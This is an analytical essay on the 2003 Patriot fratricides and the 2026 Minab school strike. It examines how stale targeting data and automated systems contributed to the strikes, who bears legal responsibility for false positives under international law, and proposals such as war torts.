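Patriot is an air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors toward them. Late on March 22, 2003, Greenwich time, a Patriot battery fired at a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The interceptor killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

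According to the Board of Inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software classified targets partly by flight profile. An anti-radiation missile descends towards the radar it is attacking, and the Tornado was descending to land.

The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria, like a low decision threshold, produce more false alarms, and a low base rate made this problem worse. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force flew no missions during the invasion, so there were probably no real ones to detect. The Patriot crew could not have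 known that in the first days of the war.

The software also took into account whether a target answered a coded radio signal called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The Tornado did not answer, and the board thought the most likely cause was a power failure in its IFF equipment, so part of the error began on the British side.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, sent the IFF signal, got no reply and fired in self-defense. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats but not the threats from Iraq or how to recognize a false alarm. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

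The crew also had little other information to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. A human made the final decision, but the main evidence available was the software's classification and an unanswered signal.

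### The F/A-18 and the American review

On April 2, 2003, Patriot interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a crew that had been told to bring its launchers to "ready" while the battery was in automatic firing mode. The crew meant only to prepare for an attack, but once the launchers were ready, the computer fired.

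About a week earlier, a US Air Force F-16 had fired at a Patriot radar after the pilot's equipment warned that the radar was tracking the jet. Nobody was hurt, but by then pilots had reason to fear their own side's air defenses.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot in January 2005. The panel found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same campaign. The panel estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

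The panel blamed the shootdowns on three problems. IFF worked poorly, as many exercises had already shown, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The different parts of the air-defense network did not share a reliable picture of the sky. Patriot also operated largely automatically, as it was designed to do under heavy missile attack, in a war where nearly everything in the air was friendly. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

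John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the system without preparing crews to supervise it. On that view, the Army had taught the crews to trust the software.

Outsiders could therefore learn which parts of the system had failed and what investigators wanted to change, but not the numerical limits on speed, altitude or angle of descent that led the system to classify a Tornado as a missile. Although publishing those limits might have helped an enemy imitate a friendly aircraft, outsiders needed them to check whether any revised limits were tight enough.

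### The strike on the school

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), an organization that investigates civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

In April the local prosecutor revised the official Iranian death toll from 168 to 156. The revised count includes 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Some news reports still give early tolls of up to 175. Many also describe the Minab school as a girls' school, but boys studied on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students.

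US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026) said the bombing of Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said a missile hit the school an hour later, while a teacher injured in the schoolyard said it hit at about 11:16. The school had told parents to collect their children, but many parents said they had half an hour or less. It was a school day, so a live view of the site that morning might well have shown children.

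The intended target was apparently the neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images that show signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 meters long, which included the school. It also reports that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the cluster of buildings.

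### How the school stayed in the target database

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base were part of one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

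The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and entered them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database from which the US military develops targets. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

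The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem was wider than Minab. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and some of the target data US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

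Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created coordinates for the Minab strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the military's preliminary findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the New York Times, which reported those findings on March 11.

The age of the imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the playground markings had appeared. If that date is right, the imagery may already have shown evidence of a school. Someone would still have had to look for it, and people had little reason to because the database listed the site as a "naval facility."

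No public evidence shows that an image classifier examined the school and mistook it for a military building. The known error was a wrong database entry that people and software passed along. More training images or a higher decision threshold would not have corrected that entry. A classifier run on a current image might have exposed the error, but only if someone had asked to compare its output with the database and acted on the result.

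### The checks that failed or never happened

In July 2026, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence. According to The New Arab's summary, the sources said that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify the data again, and that this directly contributed to the strike. If they are right, the platform's alerts did not stop the target from going forward. If the platform had blocked expired files automatically, someone would have had to make a decision before the target could proceed.

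Target vetting, a separate process, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. It is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting in this case.

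People would normally have reviewed the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to military experts cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Reviewers who noticed something odd could have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but those who saw only outdated information had little reason to ask for one. An automatic comparison for every target would have avoided this problem.

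On orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut its staff responsible for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, as summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

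It is hard to know whether the full team would have caught the error. With more than 1,000 targets on the first day, ten people would have had over 100 each, and they might have had to use the same faulty records to choose which sites to examine. Still, an internet search could have found the school, and a team whose job was to look for civilians would have had more reason to search than planners working through a strike list.

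A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and much of the target list was years old, so this figure is not the time officers spent choosing each target. But the pace left little time to correct old files, unless analysts rechecked only the targets with expired data.

Software could have done some of that work. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that it could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If such a check wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 valid targets, analysts would have had 50 extra sites to examine, or 100 hours of work at two hours each. Delaying a strike because of a false alarm usually does much less harm than failing to identify a school.

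### What Maven contributed

Albergotti's March 18 report, the first detailed account of AI's role in the Minab strike, largely cleared AI of blame. It cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed those who gather intelligence and build target lists. These sources described the Minab compound as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. At the time, AI was mainly used to find unknown or moving targets. By this account, an AI system that examined newer images or searched the internet might have prevented the strike.

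That account explains how the wrong entry survived, but it appeared 18 days after the strike, before the official investigation had finished. It also does not establish whether software helped people act on the entry without checking it. The claim that AI would probably have avoided the error describes a check that nobody is known to have run.

Bloomberg's September account added that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is an overstatement, because the officials also cited bad intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts, and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion.

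Bloomberg's account is compatible with Albergotti's central point. Analysts failed to correct the record before the war, and planners may then have trusted Maven to catch a mistake it was not set up to catch. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, as saying that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis warned that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

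The reports about warnings are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources said people ignored alerts in the target-development platform, while Bloomberg's said Maven failed to flag the problem. The alerts may have been in a program other than Maven, or they may have shown that the file was old but not that the building had changed. Commanders who dismissed a clear warning would bear more of the blame than planners who never saw one.

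It is also unclear how Maven handled this target. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. "Recommended" could mean that the software found the site itself or that it ranked an entry already on the list. The evidence about MIDB fits the second possibility better. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

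Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows whether the school was one of them. Hegseth's office referred reporters' questions about AI's role in the strike to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Palantir's response

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added functions to Maven that check the intelligence behind a target a second time, look for reasons to rule the target out, and point out contradictions that human reviewers missed.

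The update shows that Palantir could build a check for stale data within months, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective. The military may never have asked for such a check, and Lewis said that militaries rarely request features to prevent civilian harm. Buyers need to specify who will check for stale data, because some users apparently thought Maven did this, while Palantir considered it someone else's job.

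Palantir had been more willing to link its technology to the campaign's speed. In March its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, credited "the sophistication of the technology" and the quality of US service members for 2,000 strikes in 48 hours, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. He said planning had taken a fraction of the time needed in earlier conflicts of that scale. Software can speed up planning without guaranteeing that the data is accurate, but it may also remove time in which someone could have noticed a mistake.

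### What the investigators have published

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. President Trump nevertheless suggested on March 9 that Iran might have Tomahawks, but US officials offered no evidence for this. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by March 11 a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation.

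The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, sent the command the findings in April. The command then wanted to examine mistakes that went back years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarizes another CNN report. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not released it as of November 26.

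The military also held back a standard intelligence review. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the available intelligence.

CNN's sources gave two explanations. One source said the review could not take place alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

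Central Command also restricted access to its interviews with those involved, which kept information from other parts of the military as well as from Iran and the public. Commanders who were still ordering strikes may therefore have been unable to learn from the interviews. If another target file had the same defect, the people handling it might not have known what to look for.

| | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
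|---|---|---|
| Where the error began | Broad classification criteria and a missing IFF reply | An outdated database entry |
| What the software did | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Helped plan strikes; its handling of this target is unclear |
| What people did | Trusted the classification and fired within about a minute | Left the entry uncorrected and reportedly ignored warnings |
| What investigators published | A summary of the causes after 14 months | No findings after nearly nine months |

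Nine months is not unusually long for a military inquiry, and the British findings on the Tornado took longer, but the US military has released findings faster. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing at least 42 people, Central Command published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages in less than seven months. Legal scholar Crootof (2026) groups Minab with Kunduz and a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, and argues for holding the Pentagon responsible rather than AI.

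The published Patriot findings covered the classification criteria, training, communications and IFF, which made it difficult to blame only the crew or only the computer. After Minab, the organizations involved have each pointed to something outside their own control. Some Central Command staff said they had expected Maven to flag the stale data. Palantir said the data was not its responsibility. The DIA, which oversees MIDB, did not directly address the database's flaws and described its analysts' work as thorough.

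Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he was already struggling to fill targeting jobs in 2017. Investigators could use the target file's history and the platform's logs to find out who last checked the entry, whether a warning appeared and who chose to proceed.

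## Who is legally responsible for a false positive

Suppose a military knows from testing that 10% of the houses its targeting software flags are not military targets. The software flags one house as a militia command post, although no militia has ever used it. An officer approves a strike after 20 seconds, and the strike kills a family of five.

The state might be legally responsible for deaths caused by a false positive, and so might the officer, the officer's commander, the official who set the decision threshold or the pace of approvals, the software's developer, and whoever supplied the data. A state can owe reparation even if nobody meant any harm, but a court can convict a person of a war crime only on proof of what that person knew or intended.

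### The case against the state

The basic rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers widely treat as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Attributing the mistake to a state is the easy part, because the officer belongs to its armed forces. The ICRC describes a state as strictly responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, including acts that broke orders. A military intelligence agency that supplied the data is also part of the state, and a contractor's acts count as the state's if the contractor worked under the state's instructions, direction or control. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, adds that nobody has to prove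 fault or trace the physical chain of causes. A government therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm or by saying it can't tell which of its employees made the mistake.

Breach is harder to establish. If the force had the time and a drone to watch the house, a 20-second approval almost certainly broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake made after every feasible check breaks the ban on attacking civilians.

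Some read the ban objectively, so that attacking the civilian house is a breach whatever the force intended. They point out that Additional Protocol I adds the word "wilfully" only where it lists the gravest violations. Others answer that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intention to hit them. Pacholska finds modest support for this reading. In 2005 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no violation because the evidence didn't show that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent.

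*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a test, proposed by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, that makes this dispute matter less. Under the test, a state that makes an honest mistake breaks the law only if the mistake was unreasonable, because an unreasonable mistake always means that someone skipped a feasible precaution. Milanovic's example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An outdated map had led the crew to believe they were hitting a Yugoslav military supply office. Their belief was honest but probably not reasonable, since many feasible checks would have exposed the error.

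A state might instead call the deaths a technical failure, which lawyers traditionally don't count as a breach. Pacholska warns against treating every AI error this way. If the military measured that 10% of a program's flags were wrong and accepted that rate, a wrong flag is not a malfunction in the way that a bomb's steering fin snapping off is.

A state that has broken the law owes full reparation, which means restoring what can be restored, paying compensation, and acknowledging the wrong. The ICRC reports that most writers and courts consider this reparation owed to the victims' state rather than to the victims. On that view, the family's relatives would depend on their own government to bring the claim and pass on the money. Many militaries also make *ex gratia* payments without admitting fault. States make these payments even for obvious violations, so a payment does not show whether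 a strike was lawful.

### The intent that a war crime requires

Criminal law grades states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The table applies the usual grades to the approving officer and the crime of attacking civilians.

| State of mind | The officer who approved the strike | Enough for the International Criminal Court (ICC)? | Enough for the Yugoslavia tribunal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted to kill the family | Yes | Yes |
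| Knowledge | Knew that only a family lived there | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk that it was a family home, and took it without good reason | No | Yes |
| Negligence | Never thought about the risk, though a careful officer would have | No | No |

The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires "intent and knowledge" for a conviction unless it provides otherwise. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defense if it removes the required state of mind. An officer who sincerely believed the house was a command post would have a defense at the ICC even if the belief was foolish. In 2007, one panel of ICC judges tried to extend intent to people who consciously accept a risk. Another panel rejected that in 2009, and the court's appeals judges agreed with the second panel in 2014.

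The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but not negligently. The ICRC has long held the same view. Hathaway and Khan argue that this is still the customary rule, and that the Rome Statute requires more because the ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes. Other scholars treat the Rome Statute as the general standard.

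American military practice is closer to the ICC's. It generally takes "willfully" to mean "deliberately", according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026). After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none, on the grounds that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

Whether a mistake is a defense also depends on the charge. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, which killed 298 people. The missile crew probably thought they were firing at a military aircraft. That mistake might have defeated a charge of attacking civilians, but it was no defense to murder, because killing a military crew would also have been murder. Soldiers in a war between states usually have immunity from ordinary murder charges for lawful acts of war, so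 the officer in the example would rarely face such a charge.

### What a known error rate changes

These categories distinguish only between knowing that a particular house is civilian and not knowing it. An officer who has seen a measured error rate knows how often the system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about that house.

Suppose the officer approves strikes on 50 houses, which takes about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are real targets is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The officer can therefore be 99.5% sure that at least one of the approved strikes is on the wrong house, even while believing that each house is probably a command post.

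Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". A mistaken strike somewhere among the 50 houses meets that test, but a 10% chance of a mistake at any one house does not. Whether a mistaken strike counts as intended therefore depends on whether a court considers each strike separately or the whole list of houses. So far courts and investigators have looked at one incident at a time, and Hathaway and Khan observe that the law has no mechanism for dealing with systemic errors.

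There is a good argument for judging an officer's responsibility across the whole list of strikes. An officer who knowingly kills one innocent family is a war criminal, so it seems strange not to hold an officer responsible for approving 1,000 strikes, knowing that about 100 will hit the wrong house, just because nobody can say which 100.

Every army knows some of its strikes will be mistakes, and human analysts make errors too, even if nobody has measured how often. If statistical knowledge of these errors amounted to intent, almost any commander in a long war would be guilty, and the safest course for a military would be to stop measuring its errors. The officer in the example also differs from someone who wants to hit civilians, because the officer would gladly have taken the wrong houses off the list.

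The legal scholar Jens Ohlin also worries about stretching "intent" to cover recklessness. Attackers often know that a lawful strike will kill civilians near the target, and Ohlin fears that the broader definition would turn all such strikes into deliberate attacks on civilians. Ohlin would prefer a new, separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that harming bystanders near a real target is different from being reckless about whether the target is real.

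Recklessness seems the better fit for a known error rate, because it depends on whether the risk was justified. That depends less on the 10% than on how hard it would have been to reduce it. Suppose a ten-minute check would catch half of the wrong houses. Checking 1,000 houses would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 officers, and would spare about 50 families. A force that spent months preparing its target list would struggle to justify skipping the checks. A force under rocket fire from some of those houses might have a much better case, even with the same software and error rate.

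### What each person knew

No court appears to have ruled on a case like this. The table shows roughly how the outcome might change with the facts.

| | Probably no war crime | Possible war crime if recklessness is enough | War crime even under the ICC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Relied on a credible report that someone had checked the house | Knew the error rate, had an idle drone and an hour to spare, and didn't look | Saw that only a family lived there |
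| Commander | Required proper checks and had no sign that officers were skipping them | Kept the 20-second reviews after repeated reports of wrong houses | Ordered strikes on houses known to hold only families |
| Official | Set the threshold from sound tests, with proper checks to follow | Lowered it despite a warning that many more homes would be hit, with no pressing need | Set it so that civilians would be hit |
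| Developer | Disclosed the error rate | Hid tests showing that the software often flagged homes | Rigged the software to flag civilians |
| Data supplier | Forgot to update the file | Passed on the label despite strong doubts about it | Falsely labeled the house to get the family killed |

An officer who relies on software because the rules require it has a fairly strong legal defense. According to Rona's *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), a subordinate following orders would be criminally liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful, like an order to kill prisoners. An order to trust the software probably isn't manifestly unlawful.

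A prosecutor could argue that the commander ordered a crime. In *Blaškić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that this covers anyone who gives an order while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out. The prosecutor could instead rely on command responsibility, under which commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies this to military commanders who knew of the crimes or "should have known", and Hathaway and Khan compare the "should have known" standard to negligence.

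Command responsibility applies only if subordinates committed a crime. If the officer who acted on a false positive made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, however careless the commander was.

The official who set the threshold may never have heard of this house but knows more than anyone about the list as a whole. Rona thinks that those who make such policies may be easier to prosecute than those who carry out the strikes. A prosecutor would still have to connect the policy to the deaths. If the house scored 0.95 and the official had lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, the old setting would have flagged it too. The pace of approvals might then matter more than the threshold. If the official is a civilian, such as a defense minister, Article 28 also applies a stricter standard, requiring that the official knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information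 that clearly indicated them.

**The developer.** If a software engineer were prosecuted, the charge would most likely be aiding someone else's crime. In the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that an accomplice must know that their help would assist the crime, or be aware of a substantial likelihood that it would. The Rome Statute generally sets a stricter test, requiring that the accomplice acted for the purpose of assisting the crime. A developer who told the military about the system's 10% error rate and advised it to check every flag would fall far short of both standards. A developer who hid bad test results could face a fraud case or a civil claim, and the concealment would also make the officer's mistake look more reasonable. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies.

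An analyst who supplies targeting data and leaves an old entry in the database is at most negligent, which is not enough for a war crime. The US military can punish negligence as dereliction of duty, but that charge applies only to service members, so a civilian analyst would not face it. An analyst who lied about the target could be liable under the Rome Statute, which covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. If an ally supplied the data, it could share responsibility as a state, provided that it knew the circumstances that made the strike unlawful.

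### How lawyers have judged the Minab strike

Within weeks, several lawyers had published analyses of the strike on the school in Minab. They assumed that the preliminary findings were right and that US forces had hit the school because of old data. They broadly agree that the United States probably failed to take feasible precautions, but disagree about nearly everything else.

Boothby and Rona disagree over honest mistakes. Boothby (2026), a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the strike appears to have broken the ban on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Rona thinks that is doubtful if planners believed in good faith that the building was part of the base. Boothby also stresses that the strike came on the first day of a war, after a long military build-up. Planners had time to check, which makes it harder to call the mistake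 reasonable.

Commentators disagree widely about whether the strike was a war crime. Perez (2026), in *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, says it was not, because the intent is missing, but adds that knowingly using a flawed system could in future imply a form of indirect intent. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, published by Just Security, also thinks the strike falls well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute and considers dereliction of duty the more realistic charge. Kumar of Human Rights Watch argues that recklessness could be enough, and wants investigators to ask whether the school was on a list of protected sites and why the strike took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. More than 100 American experts took a similar position in a letter of April 2. Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) reports that they included former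 military lawyers.

Marta Bo goes furthest, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure here was so plain that it would be hard to deny that those responsible either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That seems too strong given what was public at the time. Ordinary incompetence also produces obvious errors, and nobody had shown what any particular person in the chain knew.

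Rona, by contrast, reads the US War Crimes Act as making a failure of precaution a war crime, because the act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule lists hospitals and buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity, but not schools. Rona argues that a school can count as one of the listed buildings, though a court might well disagree. Orenstein describes the same act as covering murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury, with an exception for collateral damage, and doesn't discuss the 1907 rule.

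Orenstein also seems to misstate the test for commanders, writing that Article 28 requires them to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That is the test for civilian superiors. The mistake matters less because Orenstein sees no underlying crime.

Boothby and Perez both fault Iran for leaving a school next to a naval base, since defenders must also try to keep civilians away from military targets. Even if they are right, this doesn't release an attacker from the duty to verify the target.

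The analyses also differ on how much the software matters. Bo writes that planners can choose which datasets such a platform uses, so feeding it outdated data would itself be a failure of precaution. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that commanders must check the AI system's reliability as well as the target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats Minab as a predictable result of combining old intelligence with systems built for speed. On these views, the relevant decisions were made long before anyone approved the strike, probably by people whom criminal law has the most trouble holding responsible.

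Most of these analyses predate CNN's July report that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify the data again. Orenstein had doubted that commanders could be liable unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. If officials were warned only that the file was old, that condition isn't met, but the warnings would still help to prove recklessness, because someone who dismisses a warning can't claim never to have thought about the risk.

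A trial looks unlikely for now. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, and Rona sees no prospect of a prosecution under the current US administration. But the War Crimes Act sets no time limit for crimes that result in death, so a later administration could bring charges, and some other countries could try Americans who traveled there.

### Whether machines create a responsibility gap

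Some philosophers think the technology itself makes it hard to find anyone to blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning may come to follow rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't foresee. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame either of them for what the machine then does.

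Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon chooses a wrong target, the programmers can say they warned that it was unpredictable, the commander can say that the weapon made the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. In 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made a legal version of the argument. They argued that a robot can't commit a crime because it can't form criminal intent, so there is no subordinate's crime for which a commander could be held liable under command responsibility.

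The argument is weaker for the software in the example. Its weights are fixed until someone retrains it, and a person approves each strike. Nobody can predict which house the software will misidentify, but the military knows its error rate, which it doesn't know for many of its human sources.

One of the three main replies from critics of the idea that there is a responsibility gap is that commanders remain answerable whatever the machine does. Pacholska argues that a commander who can't foresee that a weapon will attack only lawful targets breaks the law by using it. This is persuasive for the state's responsibility, since the commander's breach is also the state's, but less so for criminal guilt, which requires more than carelessness. Pacholska also thinks it could be unfair to blame a commander for a fully autonomous weapon that passed its legal review and then failed in the very conditions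 it was tested for. Pacholska suggests treating such a weapon as an agent of the state, which would make the state directly responsible for it.

Another reply, which Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013, is that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among developers, commanders and civilian leaders, and can do the same for autonomous weapons. This is a sensible way to run an inquiry or decide whom to discipline. Criminal courts can't use it so easily, because they judge each defendant's own state of mind and can't combine several people's minor carelessness to find one of them reckless. Rona suspects that sharing responsibility also weakens everyone's incentive to avoid mistakes.

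The reply I find hardest to answer would be that the gap is real but has little to do with AI.

Pacholska imagines a base whose automated defenses flag a group of people approaching at night with machetes. The people are villagers fleeing an attack. The commander sounds warnings and asks human sentries to confirm the threat. They do, the commander gives the order, and the villagers die. Pacholska concludes that if no other check was feasible, nobody broke the law and nobody is responsible. It makes no legal difference whether the bad information came from the software or the sentries.

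The American record fits this. Hathaway and Khan examined more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, mostly before Project Maven. To their knowledge, no US service member has ever faced criminal punishment for such mistakes. AI can widen this existing gap in accountability by producing more targets and leaving less time to check each one.

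### War torts

Rebecca Crootof has proposed filling the gap with compensation instead of prison sentences. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which someone has to pay compensation, even if it is not a crime. Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* argued that states should be similarly liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons. A later version extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

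Under the broader scheme, the relatives would have to prove that the state's strike killed the family, but not that the officer was reckless, that a longer check was feasible, or that an honest mistake counts as a breach. The state would also have a financial reason to reduce its errors. Suppose each wrongly struck house cost it $1 million. If 100 houses in every 1,000 were wrongly struck, a check that halved the errors would be worth up to $50 million per 1,000 houses, not counting the lives saved. An official choosing a threshold would then have at least one firm figure for the cost of a false positive.

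One objection is that the states that would pay the most would have to agree to the scheme. In Geneva, the United States and Russia would not accept even a non-binding text on reliable operation, so a treaty requiring them to pay compensation seems unlikely. A single state could adopt such a scheme for its own forces, though few have shown much interest in compensating people harmed by lawful attacks.

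Others may worry that rich states would treat paying compensation as permission to kill civilians. Crootof intends war torts to work alongside criminal law, which would still apply to deliberate attacks. But taxpayers would pay the compensation, and the official who lowered the threshold might never notice.

Liability for lawful attacks can also be unfair. If a militia hides among families, the attacker would pay for a danger that the militia helped create. A tribunal could reduce the award, as domestic courts do when both sides are at fault, but then the victims' relatives would receive less even though they had no say in where the militia hid.

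States already owe reparation for unlawful attacks without any proof of criminal intent. The scheme would also give the family in the example a claim of its own and a remedy for mistakes that broke no rule, neither of which it has now. The relatives would still have to show whose weapon hit the house. In Minab, video and missile fragments pointed to an American Tomahawk. Most bombed houses don't attract that much attention, and the state that carried out the strike holds the records that could settle the question.

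## How secrecy limits courts, legislators and vendors

If the parents of a child who died in the Minab school asked an American court to establish why a missile hit the school, they would need the target file and the software's logs. The Pentagon holds both, and several legal doctrines could end the case before a judge ordered it to hand over either.

### Suing the government

Nobody can sue the United States for damages unless Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims, but not those arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime or those arising in a foreign country. Both exclusions would bar a claim by the Minab parents, however careless the targeting had been.

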